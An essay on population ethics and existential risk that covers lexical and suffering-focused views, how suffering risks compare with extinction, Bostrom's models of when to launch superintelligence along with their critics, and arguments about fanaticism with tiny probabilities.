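### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child shut in a cellar. Many readers sympathise with the few citizens who leave, and some conclude that no amount of happiness could make up for the child's suffering. In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks that readers are reacting to the wrong the city does to the child. He imagines another case, in which the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery but would be lost in the effort to rescue her. He doesn't have the same reaction to that case.

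Mogensen then sets out a much stronger argument for the lexical view, although he doesn't endorse its conclusion. It starts from two claims that many people find plausible:

- Ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Enough lives that are not worth living, even if each is only slightly bad, can outweigh any number of good lives.

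The argument also needs three assumptions about how to rank populations. Completeness means we can compare any two populations. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Separability means that people whose lives are the same in both outcomes don't affect which outcome is better.

Suppose that one life of agony were no worse than a trillion slightly bad lives. By separability, two lives of agony would be no worse than one life of agony plus a trillion slightly bad lives, which would be no worse than two trillion slightly bad lives. If we keep repeating this step, we find that ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than 10²² slightly bad lives. This contradicts the claim that ten billion lives of agony are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a trillion,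 so a single life of agony must also be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

However many wonderful lives a world contains, and however happy they are, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One life of agony is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so it outweighs the wonderful lives too.

Mogensen considers it hopeless to give up transitivity and sees a serious drawback in giving up separability. Derek Parfit remarked that, without separability, research into ancient Egypt could be relevant to whether we should have children. Completeness is easier to doubt, but dropping it achieves little. It follows from the argument that some number of lives in agony, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, and ten billion is one in 10¹⁸ of those.

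Classical utilitarians reject the opening claim about agony. They accept that a large enough number of slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion people in torment, a view philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

Another view denies that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones. In one such theory, each life has two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as meaning or autonomy, and one for trivial goods and bads. To compare two populations, we add up the deep scores and look at the trivial ones only if the deep totals are equal. A great life might score (1, 0), a slightly bad one (0, −1) and a life of agony (−10, 0). A trillion slightly bad lives then can't outweigh even one great life, but eleven great lives outweigh a life of agony. Jacob Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a subtler version, in which deep scores take priority only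 when they differ by enough.

This view seems the most attractive option for people who are appalled by the lexical conclusion and by the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. It restores a finite exchange rate between great happiness and great suffering, here 10, but requires a sharp division between deep and trivial goods. It also implies that a future of merely pleasant lives could never make up for any agony.

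Lexical views have a problem with sharp divisions as well. Gustafsson compares two outcomes. In one, everybody has a century of bliss, and one person then has the briefest and mildest pain that still counts as severe. In the other, everybody has a century of pain that falls just short of severe. If avoiding severe pain has lexical priority, the century of pain for everyone is better.

Vinding replies that nearly every theory has such a threshold. A classical utilitarian, for example, thinks that one barely noticeable pain matters more than any number of neutral moments. The comparison is not very convincing, because neutral moments have no value to add up, while a century of nearly severe pain for everyone clearly has disvalue. He also suggests that extreme suffering could be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp line between them. Defenders of that idea must answer an argument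 that goes from torture to mild discomfort in small steps. If, at each step, enough cases of the slightly milder pain are worse than one case of the pain before it, then by transitivity enough mild discomfort is worse than torture. Defenders have to say that some step fails, even if it is indeterminate which one.

### Counting only suffering

In its simplest form, negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total suffering and ignores happiness. Karl Popper, the philosopher most often associated with the view, held that pleasure can't outweigh pain and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for everyone. Knutsson and Vinding find a similar priority on reducing suffering in parts of Buddhist ethics, including the work of the eighth-century philosopher Shantideva.

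The best argument for giving suffering more weight than lost happiness is that the presence of something bad seems to differ from the absence of something good. Vinding writes in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, but missing pleasure is a problem only if some existing being is deprived of it. Some theories of well-being support this by treating happiness as freedom from craving and other disturbances. Untroubled contentment would then be at least as good as ecstasy, and there would be nothing wrong with an empty universe.

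Gustafsson's main counterexample to this view is a choice between two outcomes for the same existing people. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so someone who minimises total pain must choose the second outcome. Yet nearly everyone would prefer the first, which is also more equal and far better for the worst-off person.

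Vinding replies that the problem comes from adding up pinpricks, which classical utilitarians also do. If the century is neutral instead of blissful, they too must choose one person's torture over enough pinpricks. Negative utilitarians who give lexical priority to preventing torture avoid this counterexample but face the one about nearly severe pain. Vinding's reply doesn't explain why a century of bliss should count for nothing to the people who would enjoy it.

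The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would favour painlessly ending all life, since that would minimise suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that this is no reason to prefer other forms of consequentialism, because similar arguments apply to them. A classical utilitarian, for instance, would have to approve of killing everyone if happier beings took our place. This is a good reply to a classical utilitarian, but not to someone who rejects both theories because of such cases.

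### Where the two losses are equal

Probability comes in alongside the exchange rate when we compare expected losses. Let the good future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Extinction has probability p. The suffering outcome has probability q and contains m units of suffering and no happiness, where one unit of suffering has the same intensity and extent as all the happiness in the good future. If each unit of suffering has weight k, the suffering outcome is worth −km. It loses 1 + km, because the good future is lost as well. The expected losses are

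extinction: p

suffering outcome: q(1 + km)

and they are equal when

km = p/q − 1

The table assumes m = 1 and p = 10%. It also gives the weight k above which survival itself is bad in expectation. If q is 1%, the good future has the remaining 89% probability, so the possible futures after survival have a total expected value of 0.89 − 0.01k, which is negative when k is above 89.

| Probability of the suffering outcome | Weight at which the expected losses are equal | Weight above which extinction is better than survival in expectation |
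|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 89 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 899 |
| 0.01% | 999 | 8,999 |

For a weight between the two in a row, the suffering outcome is a larger problem than extinction, but it is still good for humanity to survive. For example, someone with a weight of 30 and a q of 1% should want to prevent both, but should care more about preventing the suffering.

A footnote in *Better Futures* gives MacAskill's personal estimate that suffering should weigh 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. The estimate comes from unpublished draft work, so readers can't check the reasoning. If q, the probability of the suffering outcome, is 1%, that outcome and extinction have equal expected losses at a weight of 9, which is within his range. If q is 0.1%, the expected loss from extinction is 9 to 20 times that from the suffering outcome. For the two losses to be equal, q must be about 2% at a weight of 4 and about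 0.9% at a weight of 10. At weights between 1.6 and 3, close to the survey averages, q must be about 2.5% to 4%.

The quantity of suffering, m, matters as much as the weight. If the suffering outcome contained a hundred units instead of one, the break-even weight at a q of 0.1% would drop from 99 to about 1, and even a classical utilitarian would consider the two losses roughly equal. If Shulman is right about efficiency, m would be about 1 when one civilisation used all its resources to produce happiness and the other used the same amount solely to produce suffering. It could be much larger if the good civilisation used most of its resources for other things, and much smaller if the suffering were only a by-product.

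The result changes even more if the suffering outcome also contains happiness. Suppose it contains 99% of the good future's happiness and 0.01 units of suffering. The loss is then only 0.01 + 0.01k. With q at 1%, the weight k has to reach 999 before the expected loss matches that of extinction, although the suffering would still be astronomical.

On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering, so the formula has no break-even point. The expected loss from such suffering exceeds that from extinction for every q above zero, whether p is 1% or 99%. The probability of extinction still matters indirectly, because extinction changes how much suffering there will be. The view is hard to apply, because almost anything we do might slightly raise or lower the chance of extreme suffering, and philosophers disagree about how lexical views should handle risk.

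### Whether the lost future would have been good

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Their moral premise is that new happy lives make the world better and new unhappy lives make it worse. They predict that our descendants will tend to want what we would want on reflection, including the welfare of other sentient beings, and that they will have the technology to achieve it.

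Some arguments for preventing extinction are meant for people who care mainly about suffering. If humanity dies out, others may settle space and treat sentient beings worse than we would. Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists in the universe. Work against extinction also tends to reduce the risk of other catastrophes and encourage cooperation between countries.

DiGiovanni accepts that their conclusion is probably right for utilitarians who don't give suffering much more weight than happiness. He mainly disagrees with the moral premise, because he thinks the Very Repugnant Conclusion makes suffering-focused views at least as defensible as the total view with equal weights. On many such views, a future with far more happiness than suffering could still be bad.

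He also doubts the predictions. Someone who forecast in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Artificial minds would be even stranger to us than chickens, so we might again fail to sympathize with them. A very good future may also need many things to go right at once, as in the five-factor model, while suffering does not.

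Sceptics of s-risks point out that hardly anybody aims to cause suffering. But DiGiovanni thinks there could be a great deal of suffering that nobody intends, even if our descendants share our values.

For people who care only about suffering, whether human survival is better than extinction depends on what would replace us. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a surviving humanity would cause 10 units of suffering and relieve 2 that would otherwise exist, and that a replacement civilisation would arise with probability a and cause 20 units. Our survival then reduces total suffering if 10 − 2 < 20a, so a must be above 40%. With MacAskill's illustrative 75% chance that someone replaces us, survival is better. If the replacement would cause only 10 units, a must be above 80%, and survival is worse at the same 75% chance. DiGiovanni thinks humanity is too unlikely to relieve more suffering than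 it causes for survival to be good on such views, but he thinks the question needs more research. If AI causes our extinction, the answer depends on whether the AI's civilisation would contain more suffering than ours.

The present world offers some evidence about whether the future's value will be positive or negative, but it is a poor guide to a future full of technologies we don't have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that most people experience more positive than negative emotions. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* takes the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found, applies it to life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and gets a negative total. That calculation needs a zero point, but the survey's ladder from the worst to the best possible life doesn't mark where life stops being worth living.

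Animals make the total even harder to estimate. Mogensen cites figures of 10,000 trillion ants and about 20 billion chickens alive at any time, and many wild animals produce huge numbers of young that die almost immediately. Suffering could easily predominate today if these lives are slightly bad and enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. But it may not predominate if some human lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs them.

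The table lists the premises behind each conclusion about preventing human extinction.

| Moral premise | Prediction needed for prevention to be good | Prediction that would make it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering have equal weight | Survivors' happiness exceeds their suffering | Suffering exceeds happiness, and no worse civilisation would replace us |
| Suffering has a finite weight k | Happiness exceeds k times the suffering | Suffering times k exceeds happiness, and no worse civilisation would replace us |
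| Extreme suffering has lexical priority | Survival reduces extreme suffering overall | Survival increases it, however much happiness there is |
| Only suffering counts | Survival reduces suffering overall | Survival increases it at all |

Nobody can settle these predictions by measurement. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 5 might well reach the same conclusion as someone who gives it a weight of 1. The premises matter most when the weights are very high or lexical, because a large future will almost certainly contain at least a small amount of severe suffering.

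The Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices debate in March 2025 was about whether additional work on surviving or on flourishing is better. People who expect a good future can favor either, but those who expect a bad one have reason to favor flourishing.

DiGiovanni draws a similar practical lesson from the dispute over the sign. He firmly rejects any attempt to raise the risk of extinction, because it would wrong people with other values, discredit efforts to reduce suffering and perhaps cause other catastrophes. He also cites moral uncertainty as a reason against it. He expects that people who weigh suffering against happiness very differently could instead work together to make terrible futures less likely and to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

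## When only people already alive count

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only for the people it kills. By this measure, Bostrom wrote in *Astronomical Waste*, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He called this a large disaster, but in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease.

If humanity went extinct today, eight billion people would lose about 320 billion years of life in total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore saves an expected 3.2 billion years. At Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per year of life, that is worth $320 billion. Todd roughly estimated that $100 billion could achieve this reduction. On these figures, work on extinction risk is about three times as cost-effective as the best health charities, even if future people count for nothing. If the true cost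 is ten times higher, it is about a third as cost-effective. When future people are left out, the choice depends on ordinary cost estimates, and nobody has good ones for reducing extinction risk.

The stakes become astronomical again if some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. If those breakthroughs would let a person live for a billion years, a 1% chance of them adds ten million years to that person's expected lifespan.

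People alive now who hope to benefit from space settlement also have a reason to hurry. A delay of two centuries would be as bad for them as no settlement at all, unless medicine stops ageing before they die. On the total view, a delay of ten million years would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building it to undergoing a risky operation for a fatal disease.

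Suppose that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it works as intended, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for good. At that rate people live for another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching it now raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

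which is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people would have anyway.

The general condition allows for differences in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

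x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The threshold rises to 98.6% if life afterwards is twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. The number of extra years matters more. If ageing turns out to be hard to stop and people gain only 20 years, the threshold is 33% if quality of life stays the same.

### How long to wait

Safety research can lower the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed fraction g each year, and each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of people their lives, along with their chance of a much longer one. His formula for the best delay amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

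(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r = −ln(1 − g) is the continuous rate that corresponds to g. Without safety progress, r is zero and the formula gives 97% again. The second column of the table follows from the formula, and the delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk is now 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
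| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible. Fast progress soon makes further delay unnecessary, and with very slow progress people die waiting for very little reduction in risk. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the published table gives 14.3 years, the same as the adjacent entry, but the formula gives about 31.

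These results count a year of life in the 34th century as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years shrink to about 18 and 1,400 to about 33, so the gain from superintelligence is much smaller. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year a little less than the one before. Few of us, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled our remaining life or killed us. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. The thresholds follow from his formulas, and the delays are his own figures for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

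| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future at an ordinary rate hardly changes the delay, but it cuts the well-known risk threshold by more than half. A better life afterwards also can't justify every level of risk. At a 3% discount rate and 10% progress a year, even an infinitely good life would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below 34%, because waiting makes people more likely to get that life at all.

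### Hurry, then pause

Researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the finished system. In one of Bostrom's models, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI is available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. Suppose that AGI is five years away, that the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and that a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years once AGI is ready. If the risk today were 20%, the best pause would be about nine months. In both cases, if developers could have AGI now, it would be better still to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

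Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a fixed pause is worse than a rule that responds to safety tests, provided that whoever decides is willing to act on bad results. A pause could also backfire, he says, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. The advice to hurry depends on the assumption that there will be a burst of safety progress at the end, and nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk at any stage.

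The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simple model with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should, for their own sake, want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

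He rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would favour a later launch, since the young would then have the most at stake. One reason he rejects it is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### If failure is worse than death

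Bostrom postpones the impersonal view, on which future generations count, and topics he calls "arcane", including aliens, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. In his models, failure always means death. He mentions that AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and concludes that people could tolerate an even higher chance of building such an AI, plausibly up to 100%. But this assumes the survivors would have lives worth living.

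The following calculation is not in his paper. Keep his 40 and 1,400 years, but suppose that after a failure people live for 1,400 years at a quality of −k, where −1 means that each year is as bad as an ordinary year is now good. Launching is better than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × k × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 0.971/(1 + k).

| What failure means for people now alive | Highest acceptable risk |
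|---|---|
| Immediate death | 97% |
| 1,400 years at quality −1 | 49% |
| 1,400 years at quality −10 | 9% |
| 1,400 years at quality −100 | 1% |

This sum includes only existing people, so the whole drop from 97% to 9% comes from what they would suffer. (The number k reflects both how intense the suffering is and how heavily suffering is weighed against happiness.) The drop is smaller if only some failures lead to such suffering. If one in ten leads to 1,400 years at quality −10 and the others kill everyone, the acceptable risk is 49%. With a discount rate of 3%, the 49% and 9% in the table become 22% and 4%.

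The same figures can be used to compare extinction with permanent suffering when lives that never begin don't count. Someone who would otherwise have lived 40 more good years loses 40 by dying. Living 1,400 years at quality −1 instead would be a loss of 1,440, which is 36 times as much. If that person would otherwise have had 1,400 good years, the losses are 1,400 from dying and 2,800 from suffering, which is only twice as much. On a person-affecting view, then, the two disasters are of similar size only if existing people could have had extremely long lives.

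### Consent, children and the shares of the survivors

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Just as a surgeon asks the patient before operating, Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts they would, because he thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. That is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey data either. His formulas use people's life expectancy, and the choices people would make for themselves might be very different.

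Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation by saying it was only the result of a calculation. Bostrom has since said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies.

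Other critics point out that existing people want things for others, such as happy lives for their children and a world that carries on after them. Bostrom's paper discusses concern for relatives, but only those who are already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects the two preferences to roughly cancel out. He answers the wider objection by saying that governments, in practice, come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. His critics respond that caring less about future generations is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

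Even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to how long it is worth waiting. In the simple model with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for existing people is 9.4 years, after which the risk is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

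Another worry is that the extra years may go to only a few people. Suppose that success gives 1,400 years to one person in ten and leaves everyone else with 40. Average life expectancy after a success is then 176 years, so launching raises the average whenever the risk is below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain no extra years.

The risk can also be spread unequally. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His calculation therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. One critic argues that nearly everyone would find the second option horrifying, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, since it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replies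 that the 97% threshold marks only the risk below which life expectancy rises, not the risk that is acceptable, and that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance. Both points are fair, but they imply that a gain in life expectancy can't settle whether a risk is acceptable.

Critics also complain that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. If there is a 10% chance that medicine brings 1,400-year lives anyway, people can expect 176 years without superintelligence, and the threshold falls from 97% to 87%. The best pause can change more. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now with an 80% risk, and the best pause is 6.3 years. If the death rate had already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

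### Miserable people who do not exist yet

Almost anything we do affects who is born later, for example by changing which sperm fertilises which egg. On the person-affecting view Bostrom described in 2003, our influence over who will exist gives us no general moral reason to act, even if those people will be miserable. The Asymmetry corrects this by counting miserable future lives against an outcome, though happy ones still don't count in its favour.

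The Asymmetry treats adding a happy person as neutral, but it is hard to say what "neutral" means. If it means exactly as good as adding nobody, then adding a person with a good life is as good as adding the same person with a wonderful life, which is plainly false. Defenders can reply that adding a happy person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. But they then need another rule for comparing risky options, because calculating an expected value requires a number for each outcome.

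If adding happy lives counts as zero, the Asymmetry makes launching superintelligence look much more dangerous than it does in Bostrom's model. Suppose that a failed AI kills everyone and creates a hundred digital minds for each person who was alive, each living for 1,400 years at quality −1. The acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 1%. A successful launch might create happy minds, but on this view they don't make up for the miserable ones. Only suffering that superintelligence would prevent, such as that of animals, could raise the acceptable risk again.

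If future misery counts but future happiness doesn't, human extinction can even look like an improvement. Bostrom's figure is 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, each lasting a century. If one in a million of them is as bad as an ordinary life is good, the bad lives contain 10¹² years of misery. If humanity died out painlessly today, existing people would lose only 3.2 × 10¹¹ years of life. On these numbers, extinction is the better outcome whenever more than about one future life in three million is miserable.

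Defenders can avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones without ever raising the total for future people above zero. A mostly happy future then counts as zero, and extinction is bad because people alive today would lose 320 billion years of life, a figure that stays the same however many happy people would have followed. A future with more suffering than happiness can still be astronomically bad.

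## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous stakes should decide

On one of Bostrom's cautious estimates, lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be worth more than saving a hundred thousand people directly. Russell (2021) points out in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that someone who chose the tiny reduction would have one chance in 10²⁴ of doing any good, and would otherwise have let a hundred thousand people die for nothing. Fanaticism is the thesis that such a choice can be right however small the probability, as long as the stakes are large enough.

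### Tiny chances of great good and of great harm

Positive fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, some finite good y is large enough that a probability p of getting y is better than getting x for certain. Negative fanaticism is the view that, for any finite loss x and any p above zero, some finite loss y is large enough that suffering x for certain is better than a probability p of suffering y.

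If value has no upper limit, anyone who maximises expected value has to accept the positive form of fanaticism. A chance p of a prize worth y has an expected value of p × y, which is more than a sure x whenever y is greater than x/p. At odds of one in a billion, the prize has to be more than a billion times as good as the sure thing. But fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value maximisation, because it requires only that some prize be large enough. A cautious person who demanded a prize a trillion times as good at the same odds would still be a fanatic in this sense.

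Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria with certainty or pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day be used to run vast numbers of happy minds. The donation has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, where 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wilkinson intuitively thinks the donor should save the person, but he argues that funding the research is better if enough happy lives are at stake.

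The negative form is closer to everyday caution. Russell describes Kayla, who has a slight cough, probably from an allergy, and skips her mother's birthday because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Her sacrifice is very probably pointless, yet most people would think she did the right thing. People also buy fire insurance they expect never to use. But these risks are nowhere near as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰, so they show only that a small chance of disaster can outweigh a sure loss, not that any chance can, however small.

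A better argument for the negative form is that suffering doesn't seem to have a maximum badness. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) write in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. One of their examples, adapted here to suffering, shows a problem with setting a limit. Suppose ten billion years of misery is already almost as bad as anything can be, and someone must choose between two coin tosses.

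| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10¹⁰ years of misery | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |
| Second option | 10⁸⁰ years of misery | 1 hour of misery |

If the extra years if the coin lands heads add almost nothing to the badness, the second option can be better because it saves one second if the coin lands tails. Few people would accept that, but Beckstead and Thomas consider the negative form of fanaticism about as counterintuitive as the positive one.

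The difference affects how extinction compares with astronomical suffering. Suppose someone thinks there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. This person could give up a sure benefit to reduce the chance of extreme suffering by one in 10²⁰, if the amount of suffering were large enough, but would refuse to give it up for an equal increase in the chance of a flourishing future, however large that future would be.

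### A chain of good trades

Most people who reject fanaticism also believe that a much larger prize is worth accepting a slightly lower chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas show that these two beliefs conflict. Suppose you are certain to get one more year of happy life. Someone offers you instead a 99% chance of ten years and a 1% chance of dying today. If you accept, they offer you a hundred years, with a probability 1% lower again, and so on.

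| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in a billion |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.9, and every trade looks attractive. But after 2,000 of them you have swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death. (Beckstead and Thomas use smaller steps, of 0.1%, and 50,000 trades.)

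There are three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism, or what they call "recklessness". You can refuse one of the trades. Or you can hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity.

If you refuse a trade because ten times as many years is too little, the next offer could be a million times as many. To keep refusing, you have to say at some point in the chain that no finite prize would make up for a 1% cut in the probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this response timidity. If the chain has more steps, the cut can be even smaller, say 0.0001%.

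A raffle example shows why timidity is hard to defend. A machine saves 1,000 lives if somebody draws the golden ticket, which has a 10% chance. An engineer offers an improved machine that saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% failure rate, and saves 999 when it fails. This is clearly better, since it almost always saves ten times as many people and never saves more than one fewer. The next machine has the same failure rate and saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 9.9%, and nobody when it fails. So a timid person, who thinks that no number of lives could justify going from 10% to 9.9%, must turn down one of the engineer's improvements.

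Giving up transitivity avoids both problems but leads to others. A person with intransitive preferences might pay a small fee for each of the 2,000 trades and then pay again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response, though they think their argument is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

Wilkinson admits that refusing one of the trades in the chain may seem less strange than fanaticism, and he offers other arguments that he finds stronger.

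### Scale, distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

Some people think fanaticism is too absurd to need an argument against it. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered a 1% risk of permanent harm from an operation no worse than no risk. These findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling that small risks can be ignored, but a weaker reason to accept fanaticism, because a person could correct all these mistakes and still refuse a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success.

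His argument from scale, which a forum post titled *Summary* sets out, starts from the idea that multiplying all the stakes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose somebody rejects fanaticism at odds of one in a billion. They might think that some prize at those odds is better than saving one person for certain, but that no prize at those odds is better than saving a thousand. If we then multiply both the prize and the number of people saved for certain by a thousand, the gamble is no longer better, although only the scale has changed.

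The other possibility is that a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize is no better than any sure good, however small. Then the value of a chance must drop sharply somewhere between certainty and one in a billion. If the drop came at 1%, for example, a 0.999999% chance of saving a trillion people would be no better than a 1.000001% chance of saving one.

The sharp drop is very hard to accept. The sensitivity to scale is much easier to accept, because many people already think they should be more cautious when more is at stake. For them, this sensitivity is no further objection to rejecting fanaticism.

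The argument from distant facts is more troubling. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, we can create happy lives in our own galaxy, and other happy lives may exist in a galaxy we can never affect. N is a trillion times as large as n, and the probability p is a trillion times as large as q.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy, whatever we do | n | 0 | 0 |
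| Lives added by option B | 0 | n | 0 |
| Lives added by option C | N | 0 | 0 |
| Total with option B | n | n | 0 |
| Total with option C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Option C is obviously better than B if we look only at what we add, because it gives a trillion times as many lives a trillion times the chance of existing. But if we also count the people in a galaxy that nobody here can affect, B offers n lives with probability p + q, and C offers many more lives with the very slightly lower probability p. A timid view implies that in some case like this C is not better, since no increase in the number of lives makes up for the small loss of probability. The timid chooser would therefore reject the obviously better option because of people the choice cannot affect.

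Wilkinson has a similar argument about the past. On some views that avoid fanaticism, whether to take a gamble today can depend on how many people flourished in ancient Egypt, as in Parfit's remark about Egyptology. Other views avoid this when the number is known, but Wilkinson thinks they do worse when it is uncertain. His example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. If we are uncertain enough about how well life went there, adding that uncertain past to both options can make the gamble more likely than the safe option to reach some levels of total value and at least as likely to reach every other level, which makes the gamble better. Yet if archaeologists discovered exactly how well life went, the gamble would no longer be better, whatever they found. Someone who rejects fanaticism would therefore have to prefer the gamble now, knowing that she would withdraw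 that preference once she learned the truth.

### The St Petersburg game

Russell thinks neither argument about distant facts succeeds. His objections use a gamble that philosophers and mathematicians have discussed for three centuries, the St Petersburg game. In his version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, two happy lives come into existence. If it happens on the second there are four, on the third eight, and so on. The expected number of lives is

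½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every possible result is finite. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives will think the game better than any result it could have.

The following case is a serious problem for fanaticism as well as for expected value. Suppose there are two separate games, one with a blue coin and one with a red coin, and you hold a ticket for the blue game. However the blue game ends, you will pay a fee to swap its result for a ticket to the red game. But the two tickets are equally good before anyone tosses a coin, so you could have taken the red ticket at the start and kept the fee.

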